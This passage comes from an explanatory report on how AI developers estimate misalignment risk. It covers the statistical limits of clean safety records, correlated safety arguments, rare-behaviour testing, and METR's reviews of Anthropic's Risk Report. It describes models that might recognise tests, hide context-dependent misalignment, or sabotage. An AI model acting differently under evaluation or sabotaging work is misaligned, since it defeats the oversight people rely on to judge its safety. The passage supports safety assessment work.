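After ten successes, the estimated chance of another is about 92%. A good record with earlier models can therefore show that a problem is unlikely, and Anthropic claims no more than that for the record alone. Such a record cannot show that the chance of a problem is one in a million. The new model may also differ from its predecessors in a way that matters.

The combined strength of the four reasons depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each one alone cut the odds of a problem by a factor of five, and they were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. If all four relied on tests that the models could recognise, the combined factor might be close to five. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also warns that dangerous tendencies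 might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes its treatment of these subjects as less formalised than the argument about misalignment.

Developers have begun to go beyond ordinary behavioural evaluations. Anthropic has tried forecasting rare behaviour and, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, logit amplification, while Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed past conversations. If a behaviour never appeared in a replay of 1.3 million conversations, about the size of their study, its probability could still be as high as 2.3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that would mean up to 2,300 failures, which is acceptable for many mild faults but far too many for a severe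 one.

Outside evaluators have worked with very different amounts of evidence. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 using its own measurements of the model and some unpublished evidence from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but made no redactions.

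Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A count of zero from a test that is too small has the same weakness. As models become able to do more damage, limited capability will be a weaker reason for calling them safe, and developers will need stronger evidence about how often models misbehave or how reliably safeguards stop them.
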